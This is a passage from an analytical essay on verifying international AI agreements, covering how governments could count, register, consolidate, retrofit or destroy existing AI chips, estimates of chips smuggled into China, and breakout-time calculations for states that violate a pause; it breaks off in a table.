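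Aarne and Petrie's argument also requires the leaders to turn their advantage into defences before others catch up, which may not take long. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on one consumer GPU lag the frontier by a year or less on several tests. Training a model takes far more hardware than running one, but a state that broke an agreement might only need to copy and adapt an existing model. Software companies can fix most security flaws within a year, but building defences against a new biological weapon could take much longer.

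Koopmanschap and Barten think that a falling compute threshold lets more actors violate an agreement and reduces the size of the site they need. They estimate that satellites begin to lose the ability to tell a data centre from other buildings at around 10,000 H100e. In the example above, a violator needs 200,000 H100e to finish its run in 73 days. That requirement would fall below 10,000 H100e after 2.7 years at a yearly gain of 3x, 1.7 years at 6x, and 13 months at 16x. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that better hardware shrinks the site further, but this applies only to violators with new chips, since an H100's space and power needs do not change.

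Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring inside declared data centres to cope with a falling threshold because inspectors check each chip individually. This expectation does not cover legacy chips without built-in security, and they call it an open question whether devices outside the chip could verify every case. Their analysis does not address how quickly the threshold will fall, so it supports preparing for small violators but does not show when they will become a serious threat.

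Aarne and Petrie want an international body to follow the state of the art and tighten an agreement's limits on unprotected clusters if the systems that people can train on them turn out to be more dangerous than expected. They would also set a fairly low size threshold for registering chips, because a register costs little and makes it possible to extend oversight later. In practice this brings them closer to Koopmanschap and Barten, who regard tighter limits as unavoidable rather than as a response to new evidence, but under either view lower limits help only against owners who accept them.

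MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, responds to better algorithms by setting very low limits from the start. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in the 73-day example, and would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would be monitored and limited to approved techniques. These limits still leave a gap, because the draft's cluster rules apply only above 16 H100e. A cluster of exactly 16, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, could do 10²² operations in nine days and 10²³ in three months, though it would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁴.

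An agreement could also try to slow algorithmic progress. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether measures such as research bans would delay the fall in the threshold. If a ban cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3x to 1.5x, the old chips' effective compute would grow about threefold in three years instead of 23-fold. The ban would no longer bind a state that broke out, but that state would have to start from the less efficient algorithms available when it left.

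## Finding, consolidating and retrofitting the old chips

Old chips wear out slowly, and better algorithms make the surviving ones more useful. Governments that want the stock to shrink faster therefore have to count and register the chips, move them to monitored sites, add controls to them, or buy and destroy them. All of these steps depend on knowing where the chips are. Using public sources, researchers can match more than three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity to an owner, but only about 15 per cent to a building.

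### Counting the chips from sales records

A census would start with the chipmakers, because there are few of them and each knows its direct customers. Those customers would then report which chips they had installed, resold or stored. Governments could probably collect the records within weeks. Reconciling them would take longer, since a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company before anyone switches it on.

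Epoch AI has built a rough version of such a census from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million units to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. In a separate survey of the largest data centres, it located 15 per cent of the total.

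Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100e. The total matches Epoch AI's estimate that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The Chinese figure is also too low to be a count of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported about 220,000 H100e of H20s before the United States restricted their export. An H20 is less than a sixth as fast as an H100, so those imports alone were more than 1.3 million chips. The 15 per cent is also a share of computing capacity, according to a statement by Epoch AI in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

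Inspectors would have to visit individual chips, so their workload would depend on the number of devices. The 3.36 million H100e with smaller or unknown owners could be far more than 3.36 million devices if many of them are much slower than an H100.

Most of the capacity without a known address is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI's survey looked only for the largest sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a similar effort that gathered public data on more than 500 systems, covering an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A government could ask Google or Microsoft for a list of its data centres, but would then have to check the answers.

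Outsiders can check some data centers. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI estimates that one Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100e and has 237 megawatts of power for its computers. It used satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and data on which chips were available and how efficient they were. Epoch could work out the likely chip generations, but its listing of Google DeepMind as the site's user is speculative. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, compared company announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis. The announcements and images did not always agree, so the report advises against relying only on permits and official timelines.

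Analysts can also check a national total by estimating how much compute a country's AI companies would need for the work they do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at about 2.8 million H100e this way, almost the same as a colleague's estimate from chip supplies. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. The one who estimated demand acknowledges that this method involves much more guesswork than counting supplies and that both figures could be wrong. A government that found a large gap between supply and demand would know that its census was missing something, but not where to look.

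### What the records miss

Sales records are least reliable where someone has a reason to falsify them. US export rules have given Chinese buyers such a reason since 2022, so smuggling estimates are the best available evidence of how many chips a census would miss. Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is 660,000 H100e, and the top of its range is 1.6 million.

Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's database of alleged diversions. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. Epoch AI estimates this at about 141,000 H100e. The second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's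 sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e, but nobody has proved that they went to China.

Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. The first starts from the alleged diversions, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that a quarter of all smuggling is detected, partly because about a quarter of tax evasion is detected. This gave 530,000 H100e.

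The second estimate starts from the black market in China, where journalists had counted the sellers and asked some of them how much they sold. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that buyers import without going through a seller, which it took to be about 18 per cent of the total. This gave 700,000 H100e.

The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI thinks that anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of smuggling could come to light, and that range alone changes the first estimate eightfold. An earlier estimate of 452,000 H100e by the analyst Aqib Zakaria is not independent confirmation, because it extended a CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based its model of the black market on the same CNAS work.

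Other gaps in the records have nothing to do with smuggling into China:

- Resellers and distributors may not know who ends up with a chip. US rules require exporters to trace the final user, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from a Washington research group, finds that enforcement is still weak among these middlemen.
- Chinese companies can buy through subsidiaries abroad. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says nobody knows how many chips they bought this way, and that orders from Southeast Asia have surged.
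- A state can hold components instead of finished chips. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished processors. It also stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory after plans to restrict its export leaked.

A census that counted only finished accelerators would miss stocks of dies and memory, which a state could assemble into new unprotected chips after the mandate date. A mandate should therefore treat these parts as part of the legacy stock.

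The unaccounted stock consists of chips that no declaration, record or inspection has located. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace much of the 4.5 million H100e without a named owner, which would leave about one million. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The smuggling estimate is below that limit, but the top of its range is above it.

### Registration

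Registration keeps the census up to date. Owners declare each chip, its location and any sale, and inspectors check the declarations. A register needs a law in each country and a way to tell one chip from another. Serial numbers are not reliable enough, so inspectors would have to authenticate each chip with its cryptographic key, if it has one, or put a seal on it.

Inspectors can verify a register without seeing every chip. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1 per cent elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 299 chips chosen at random from the list, they have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, they need to request about 3,000 for the same chance. Megaspeed's missing GPUs came to light through a similar check, which compared imports with the chips on site.

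However, one visit shows only where the chips are on that day, so a register needs repeated visits or chips that regularly report their location. Epoch AI's collection of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order, even though the order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

Random checks also cannot reveal undeclared chips, because those chips are not on the list. Inspectors have to find them by other means.

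### Finding hidden sites

A hidden data centre has to get rid of heat and draw power. Satellites can see the cooling equipment, the clearest outward difference between a large data centre and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten show how that difference disappears as sites get smaller.

| Site | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: the site needs about 2,000 m², and only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
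| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Little: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

The common claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts relies on a single study. Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it identified every one above 10 megawatts. It missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than published research describes.

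Satellites detect power and cooling, so the limit on hidden computing capacity, measured in H100e, depends on the chips inside the building. Ten megawatts supports about 10,000 H100e with H100s, about 15,000 with B300s and about 35,000 with Rubins. If the mandate comes late enough for the legacy stock to include Rubins, a violator could hide more than three times as much computing capacity in a building of the same power as with H100s.

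Electricity records have the same weakness as images. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most businesses, but a search for loads above 10 megawatts would also turn up factories that run continuously and cryptocurrency mines, of which there are 137 known in the United States. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site in the first group but would struggle to visit all of the second. They would also need help from electricity companies, which a state hiding chips could refuse.

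Informants may be more useful than satellites for finding smaller sites, because people have to install the chips, keep them running and write the software. CNAS (2025) proposed a whistleblower programme to find smuggled chips, along with a joint team of intelligence analysts and export-control officials. Smaller sites need fewer staff, though, so they have fewer potential informants.

All of this assumes that the owner is not trying hard to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. They say the evidence on deliberate concealment is thin. A state could also split its hidden chips between many buildings, for example by spreading a million H100e across a hundred sites of 10,000 each. The slow links between sites would mainly hinder pretraining.

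### Searching once

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored site, the only hidden chips will be ones that already existed when the agreement began. Governments would then have to search for hidden capacity only once, at entry. This is a large advantage because the unaccounted stock could not grow, and wear would slowly reduce it.

The advantage holds only if tracking is complete. If monitored chips leak out or someone assembles chips from hoarded dies, the hidden stock grows again.

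An agreement has to set a size below which inspectors ignore hidden clusters, but better algorithms reduce the size at which a cluster becomes dangerous. If inspectors looked only for clusters above 10,000 H100e at entry, and algorithms then became three times as efficient each year, a cluster of about 1,100 H100e could do the same work after two years. Inspectors would have to go back for the clusters they had ignored, which would be too small for satellites to find. It is therefore safer to search at entry for clusters much smaller than the ones that are dangerous at that time.

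### Where the figure of 98.5 per cent comes from

Plan A depends on the United States and China finding nearly all of each other's existing chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent. It argues that most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

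The figure comes from the plan's supplement on covert projects. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its main estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity by the start of the deal. This assumes that China began a year earlier and acted competently, and that the United States carried out Plan A's policies competently. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the median as roughly 0.5 per cent. The hidden 1.5 per cent in Astral Codex Ten's account is therefore slightly above the pessimistic end of the range.

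These are percentages of the world's capacity, which makes diverting chips sound easier than it is. China has only about a tenth of that capacity, so diverting 1.5 per cent of the total would mean hiding about 15 per cent of its own chips. Astral Codex Ten also writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips in audited sites, but the quoted estimate does not support this much stronger claim. At the estimate's median, inspectors would account for about 95 per cent of China's chips.

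The estimate is also about what China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. American officials might suspect a diversion well before they could prove it. The percentage doesn't predict whether they would then refuse to sign or sign and keep looking, which is a political question.

The assumption that diversion starts one year before the deal is questionable, because smugglers have been moving chips into China for commercial reasons for years. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they had moved about 3 per cent of the world's stock by the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A assumes would stay hidden. But many of these chips probably run in ordinary commercial data centres that inspectors would visit. Growth in the world's stock would also shrink the smuggled share. The commenter gives the median diversion as 1.5 million H100e, and if that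 is 0.5 per cent of the stock, the world total would be about 300 million. The chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would be only 0.2 per cent of that total, though later smuggling would add to them.

However, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* notes that as the world builds more compute, inspectors have to verify a larger share of it to rule out a hidden project of a given size. To be sure that nobody was hiding 200,000 H100e, they would have to account for 99 per cent of a stock of 20 million, but 99.93 per cent of a stock of 300 million.

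Critics disagree about whether the estimate understates or overstates the risk. The commenter who quotes the supplement thinks 1.5 million H100e is enough to be dangerous, and asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering algorithms that the deal had banned. Someone replied that the figure leaves out the chance of detection. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks neither government would attempt a covert project in a world frightened enough to sign such a deal. They put the chance that spies would discover one at more than 70 per cent, and add that GPUs mostly break after about five years, which would hurt a project with no new supply. The failure records do not support that claim about GPU lifespan.

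The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The estimate is best treated as a considered guess, and nobody has tested it by trying to find a country's chips.

### Moving the chips to monitored sites

Once inspectors know where the chips are, governments can leave them in place and monitor each building, or gather them into fewer buildings. MIRI's draft treaty would gather every cluster above 16 H100e into declared facilities within 120 days, and Plan A would also move nearly all chips to audited data centres.

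Consolidation allows inspectors to control chips that have no governance features. They can watch the machines with cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some declared computations to check the results. If they still cannot tell what some chips are doing, under MIRI's draft the owner switches those chips off and the inspectors check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient to control declared chips, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

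MIRI's treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and MIRI fears that fairly small amounts of compute might be enough, so the treaty covers all but the smallest clusters. Its limit of 16 H100e would cover university laboratories and many ordinary companies. An agreement aimed only at the biggest developers could exempt thousands of small owners. If the earlier estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts is right, inspectors would have thousands of sites to check, though not all of them contain accelerators.

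Most of the world's capacity would not have to move, because the big data centres could become declared facilities where they stand. Suppose the stock is 20 million H100e and a tenth of it is 2 million H100s at small sites. Owners would have to move 250,000 servers, or about 2,100 a day for 120 days, and the new sites would need about 2 gigawatts of spare power. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so there would be no time to build that capacity after signing. Many of the chips would have to wait in storage under seal, which would satisfy the treaty but anger their owners.

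Consolidation does not cover chips that nobody has found. It also offers little protection against open breakout, because a state that expels the inspectors would already have its chips in a few large buildings with power and cooling. Other states would at least know where to direct sabotage or an attack.

Under Plan A, as described in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could expect to defend them against its rival, so if the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own equipment as it left. Both would then fall back on smaller, agreed reserves of compute in "cold storage", in proportion to what they had before the deal. Plan A describes this for chips built after the deal, but the arrangement matters more for legacy chips because nothing else would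 stop them from working. Its weakness is that each side must trust the demolition to work and agree in advance to place much of its compute within its main rival's reach.

### Adding controls to old chips

Retrofitting could make old chips harder to misuse without moving or scrapping them. There are three main ways to do it.

| Method | What it needs | Time to prepare | After an open breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
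| Firmware licences | Chips that accept only firmware signed by the maker | Probably the shortest | Chips stop when their last licence expires, unless the owner defeats the firmware |
| Secure enclosures | Physical work on every server | 1 to 3 years (Scher and Thiergart) | The state has to open each enclosure, which delays it only if opening one disables the chip |
| Monitoring of power and network traffic | Equipment and inspectors in every data centre | 1 to 2 years (Astral Codex Ten) | No effect |

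Firmware licences are the cheapest of these options because the manufacturer writes one update for millions of chips. But the owner has to install the update and could later try to reinstall the old version. Some chips can block older firmware, but others may not be able to. The hardware also wasn't designed to resist tampering by its owner, so a state laboratory has a good chance of finding a flaw that lets it bypass the licence on every chip of that model.

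Enclosures avoid some of these problems by surrounding the chip with a case that reveals or reacts to tampering. They can fit around chips of several generations, but someone has to take each server out of service, fit the case and make sure the chip still gets enough cooling. If a team could fit enclosures to ten servers a day, 100 teams would need 250 days to cover 2 million chips in servers of eight. The rate is invented, but it shows that installation could take about as long as some of the development.

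Chips of any age can be monitored from outside. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a data centre whose owner has agreed to monitoring but will exploit any gap that carries little risk of detection. Inspectors install network taps, devices that intercept the traffic between the accelerators and their users or between servers. The taps must cover all or almost all of this traffic, because the owner could send the data for a forbidden computation through any untapped connection.

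Inspectors have the advantage in this arrangement because a single discovery exposes the cheat, whereas a computer's defenders usually have to block every attack. If each attempt to evade the taps has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, an owner who tries twenty times has an 88 per cent chance of getting caught. The inspectors lose this advantage if the owner no longer cares about being discovered.

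The technology is still at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, offers a first high-level design, intended for critics to improve on paper before anyone attacks a prototype in a laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one to two years may therefore be optimistic. Until devices outside the chip can cover every case, the alternatives for an old chip are on-site inspectors or being left switched off.

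Governments could combine the methods by monitoring the largest sites first, using firmware licences as a second barrier, and later putting the fastest chips in enclosures. If a state expelled the inspectors, only the licences and enclosures would still slow it down.

Aarne and Petrie expect that owners would recall and retrofit only some of the existing chips. Owners have less financial reason to put an enclosure on an old chip than on a new one, because the enclosure costs roughly as much to fit but the old chip does less work and may be replaced within three years. The owners most willing to send in their chips are also the least likely to misuse them, while a state planning a breakout would hand over its slowest chips and keep the rest.

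Aarne and Petrie consider a partial retrofit enough because they look at the old chips' share of the world's compute. MIRI considers it insufficient because it looks at how many old chips there are. They largely agree about what the hardware can do, so this difference explains much of the gap between their proposals.

### Buying and destroying the chips

Destruction is the only one of these steps that an owner cannot reverse after leaving the agreement. Inspectors would check each chip against the register and watch it being crushed. Negotiating who pays would probably take longer than the physical work.

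The price depends on when governments buy. Epoch AI estimates the price of a new Blackwell B200 at $33,000 to $42,000, or roughly $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e. At that rate, replacing the world's 20 million H100e would cost around $300 billion, and replacing China's 2 million would cost around $30 billion. Used chips become much cheaper over time. By March 2026, second-hand V100s cost less than 1 per cent of their original price.

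Governments could therefore save most of the money by waiting until owners were ready to replace their chips and then offering slightly more than the second-hand price. Operators of data centres that are short of power would be glad to swap old chips for protected new ones. But most legacy chips will probably be less than a year old on the mandate date, so most of the stock would stay expensive for at least two more years and could be used in a breakout during that time.

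A buyback is also unlikely to attract smuggled chips, the ones inspectors most want. These can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so an offer based on the normal market price would be too low. Paying more would reward smugglers and might encourage them to steal chips to sell to the government.

Between rival states, the size of the cut matters more than the price. To get down to the 200,000 H100e of the 73-day example, China would have to destroy 90 per cent of the 2 million H100e it had at the end of 2025. The United States, with about 14 million, would have to destroy nearly 99 per cent. Smaller cuts would make a breakout slower but still possible, and if both countries cut by the same percentage, the United States would still have about seven times as much computing capacity as China.

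A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes a much more drastic approach, in which governments would destroy a large part of the existing GPUs, the chip factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment that makes those machines. Governments would also disperse the engineers who know how to rebuild the factories and machines. The commenter thinks that if the agreement collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train frontier systems again, and that states could negotiate a new pause in that time.

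One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs would be insignificant in a world full of data centres, but could be a serious force in a world without them. If 1 million of the world's 20 million H100e were hidden, destroying 90 per cent of the declared chips would raise the hidden share from 5 per cent to about a third.

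## How breakout time changes year by year after a mandate

Even after a census, a retrofit and a buyback, some legacy accelerators would still work and some would still be missing. The time a violator would need to build a forbidden system with them depends mainly on how many chips it can use and how much computation the system requires. Both fall after a mandate, but the required computation falls much faster.

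### The breakout formula

A violator has to get its chips ready and then run the computation, so

breakout time = preparation time + F / (N × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × u).

F is the number of operations the forbidden system needs. N is the legacy capacity the violator can use, in H100e. One H100e has a peak rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and u is the fraction of that peak the chips sustain in practice. Dividing F by the product of the other three terms gives the breakout time in seconds.

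Suppose training the system takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the violator has 500,000 H100e, and the chips sustain 30 per cent of their peak. Together the chips perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second and finish the run in 1.7 million seconds, or about 19 days.

Preparation may take only days if the chips are already in a working data centre. A violator that had to build one first would need at least four months, which is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far and six times as long as the run.

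The value of u may also be too high. An H100's peak rate in 16-bit numbers is half its 8-bit peak, so a 16-bit training run would have to sustain 60 per cent of the 16-bit peak to reach 30 per cent of the 8-bit one, which is hard on a large cluster. At 30 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the run would take 39 days.

### Why 19 days is a floor

The 19 days cover one training run that works the first time. If that run accounts for a fifth of the violator's total computation, as in the earlier example, the whole programme takes 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the same chips need 97 days.

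F is also a guess. Analysts can estimate a state's nuclear breakout time from its uranium stock and enrichment plants, but no comparable science exists for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. New capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and researchers have a poor understanding of how training compute relates to performance. A violator could use 5 × 10²⁶ operations and get a mediocre model, or reach a dangerous capability with far fewer. The formula gives the shortest time for a chosen F, but it can't be used to check whether that F is right.

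Adding chips also speeds up research less than it speeds up a training run. In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace, so a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute works at a tenth of the leader's speed. Followers make up some of the difference by learning from the leader. In the model, a follower that starts six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress this way. With as much compute as the leader, it would catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.

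The 12 months is an assumption about catching up, not a measurement. Gan took the figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario and set the model's parameters to produce it. Still, it is a reasonable reminder that the same violator might need weeks for a run and a year to reach the frontier.

### Open and secret violators

An open violator can seize every legacy accelerator on its territory, so N is large and the margin equals the whole breakout time. Seizing every chip would shut down the country's commercial AI services, and the state would probably run pretraining only at its largest sites.

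A secret violator can use only chips that are unaccounted for, so the number available to it (N) is small. It may have prepared its site before the agreement began, and detection may take years.

The table compares the two for the example above, with u = 0.3, no preparation time and an assumed detection time of one year. The margin is for the whole programme.

| Violator | Legacy H100e | One run | Whole programme | Detection time | Margin |
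|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with China's stock at the end of 2025 | 2 million | 5 days | 24 days | None | 24 days |
| Secret, with every chip smuggled into China by then | 660,000 | 15 days | 74 days | 1 year | −10 months |
| Secret, with one large hidden site | 100,000 | 97 days | 16 months | 1 year | 4 months |
| Secret, with one small hidden site | 10,000 | 2.7 years | 13 years | 1 year | 12 years |

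The open violator finishes fastest, but the other parties still have 24 days to respond. The secret violator with 660,000 H100e takes three times as long but leaves them no time to respond, because it finishes ten months before they find out. This holds across Epoch AI's whole range for smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, because even with the smallest stock the violator would finish the programme in less than six months. This row is an extreme case, though, since the state would first have to collect chips that many separate companies now hold.

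Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide a 100,000 H100e site only with difficulty. If detection took three years instead of one, the site's margin would fall from plus four months to minus 20 months.

A slower project also gives investigators more time to find it. If they have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a secret site each month, they would discover the 16-month project before it finished 56 per cent of the time, and the 13-year project almost certainly. With a 1 per cent chance each month, the figures would be 15 and 80 per cent. Removing hidden chips therefore lengthens the project and makes its discovery more likely.

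The real values of those monthly chances are unknown. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Whether someone blows the whistle depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are, and a site with 10,000 H100e needs few.

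A positive margin is useful only if somebody can act within it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify a response after detection. In Gan's model, the other country responds by restarting its own frontier development, and in his main example cooperation holds only while that country has at least 6.9 months to do so. On the floor estimate, an open violator with 2 million H100e leaves less than one month. Unless governments had agreed on a response in advance, the violator's programme would probably finish before they settled on one.

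### The legacy stock over five years

Let s be the survival rate, the fraction of legacy capacity still working after one year, and let g be the yearly growth factor of the world's total capacity after subtracting chips that drop out of use. After t years, legacy capacity has shrunk to sᵗ of its original size and total capacity has grown by a factor of gᵗ, so the legacy share is (s/g)ᵗ. The earlier dilution formula, 1/gᵗ, is the case where every old chip survives (s = 1).

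The table shows this share under two assumptions about production. In the fast case, world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022. In the capped case, factories make only enough protected chips to replace the old ones that go out of use, so total capacity stays constant. The last column shows the old chips' effective compute relative to its level on the mandate date, assuming algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

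| Years after the mandate | Legacy share, fast growth (g = 3.3, s = 0.85) | Legacy share, capped production (g = 1, s = 0.85) | Effective compute of the old chips (s = 0.9, algorithms 3 times better a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 26% | 85% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7% | 72% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 61% | 20 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 52% | 53 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 44% | 143 |

In the fast case, the old chips' share falls mainly because production grows. If 95 per cent of the old chips survived each year, as the failure records suggest, their share after three years would be 2.4 per cent instead of 1.7. Slower production growth would raise it more, to 3.9 per cent if production grew by a factor of 2.5 a year.

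In the capped case, the old chips' share of world capacity depends on how many survive each year. The table assumes 85 per cent, which favours the agreement because owners would have to scrap many working chips. At 95 per cent, the old chips would still make up 77 per cent of world capacity after five years.

The growth in the last column comes from algorithmic progress. If that progress stopped, the old chips would have 59 per cent of their original effective compute after five years. With threefold yearly progress, they would have 80 times their original effective compute after five years, even if only 80 per cent of them survived each year.

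With the values in the last column, the breakout formula gives very different times depending on the target. A secret site with 100,000 H100e needs 16 months to complete the programme if it starts on the mandate date. A violator that starts two years later on the surviving chips needs 67 days if the dangerous capability stays the same, but 41 years if the programme has to keep up with a frontier whose training runs use five times as much computation each year.

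Under a pause the frontier does not move, so the 67-day figure is closer to the truth. But judging by Gan's model, protecting new chips would still gain some time. The follower's catch-up time in that model falls from 12 months to 5.7 over two years because compute doubles every six months, and that growth would stop if the protections on new chips held.

If the follower's compute stays at its starting level, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months, whether the breakout begins on the first day of the pause or two years later. If better algorithms instead multiply the old chips' effective compute by 2.7 each year, the catch-up time falls from about 13 months to just under 8 over the same two years. Protected chips would slow this decline but not stop it.

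### Plan A's covert project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a secret project with about 500,000 H100e, the same number as in the worked case. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development. The secret project therefore has about 0.25% of the world's computing capacity, and about 0.5% as much as the declared researchers have.

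The breakout formula gives 19 days for one training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on these chips. That run might produce a strong model by today's standards, but a hidden project would then have to make years of research progress beyond it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects such a project to need "somewhere north of a decade" before its AI could start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and give its owner a decisive advantage.

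The authors expect the covert project's research to progress slowly because they consider compute a main driver of research and the project has so little of it. Under Gan's assumption about research, progress would be similarly slow. With 200 times less compute, the project would need about 14 years to repeat what the declared researchers do in one.

This reasoning holds only if the project has to do its own research. Plan A requires companies to make their AI research public, so a secret project could read it. This is one of the main reasons Plan A recommends improving AI more through larger training runs and less through better algorithms. Where algorithms do improve, it recommends that governments favour kinds that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or methods that work only at great scale.

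A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that this would not be enough, because researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter thought the plan should also restrict the spread of technical knowledge. Another reader replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, so a small group would be unlikely to make such a discovery. A third pointed out that Plan A deliberately builds up compute while holding algorithms back, so if someone eventually did make an easy discovery, it would have a larger effect than if compute were scarce.

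Even ordinary algorithmic progress can greatly shorten a project limited to a fixed set of chips. Suppose the project would take ten years at its starting efficiency. If all algorithmic improvements reached it, it would finish in 2.3 years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and in four years if they became 1.5 times as efficient. These figures show how sensitive a ten-year estimate is to how many improvements leak to the project. They do not replace the AI Futures Project's estimate, which presumably already includes some leakage.

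Finding more chips gains little compared with this. If inspectors found half of the project's 500,000 H100e, the remaining computation would take twice as long. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would cancel that delay in about seven and a half months. The objection is strongest against a plan that relies mainly on a good census, and weaker against one that slows the spread of algorithms. Nobody knows whether governments could slow that spread for ten years while keeping research public.

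The discovery of a sufficiently efficient training method would make the size of the hidden chip stock irrelevant. In the discussion of the announcement, one participant asks how any deal could remain stable if the American and Chinese governments could each secretly run an extremely efficient method. Astral Codex Ten concedes that agreements that do not require trust become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, and gives this as one reason for Plan A to finish its work within a decade or two.

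### The fastest route sets the margin

A violator will take the fastest route, so breakout time depends at first on chips made before the mandate and later on how long a state needs to defeat the protections on newer chips.

The table shows when this change happens for an open violator with 2 million legacy H100e. Its programme needs 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations on the mandate date and five times as many each year after that, to keep up with the frontier. A tenth of its chips drop out each year. Defeating the protected chips and then training on them takes 12 months in one version and 24 in the other, and both of these durations are invented.

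| Years after the mandate | Legacy route | Agreement's breakout time if defeating protections takes 12 months | Agreement's breakout time if it takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 days | 24 days | 24 days |
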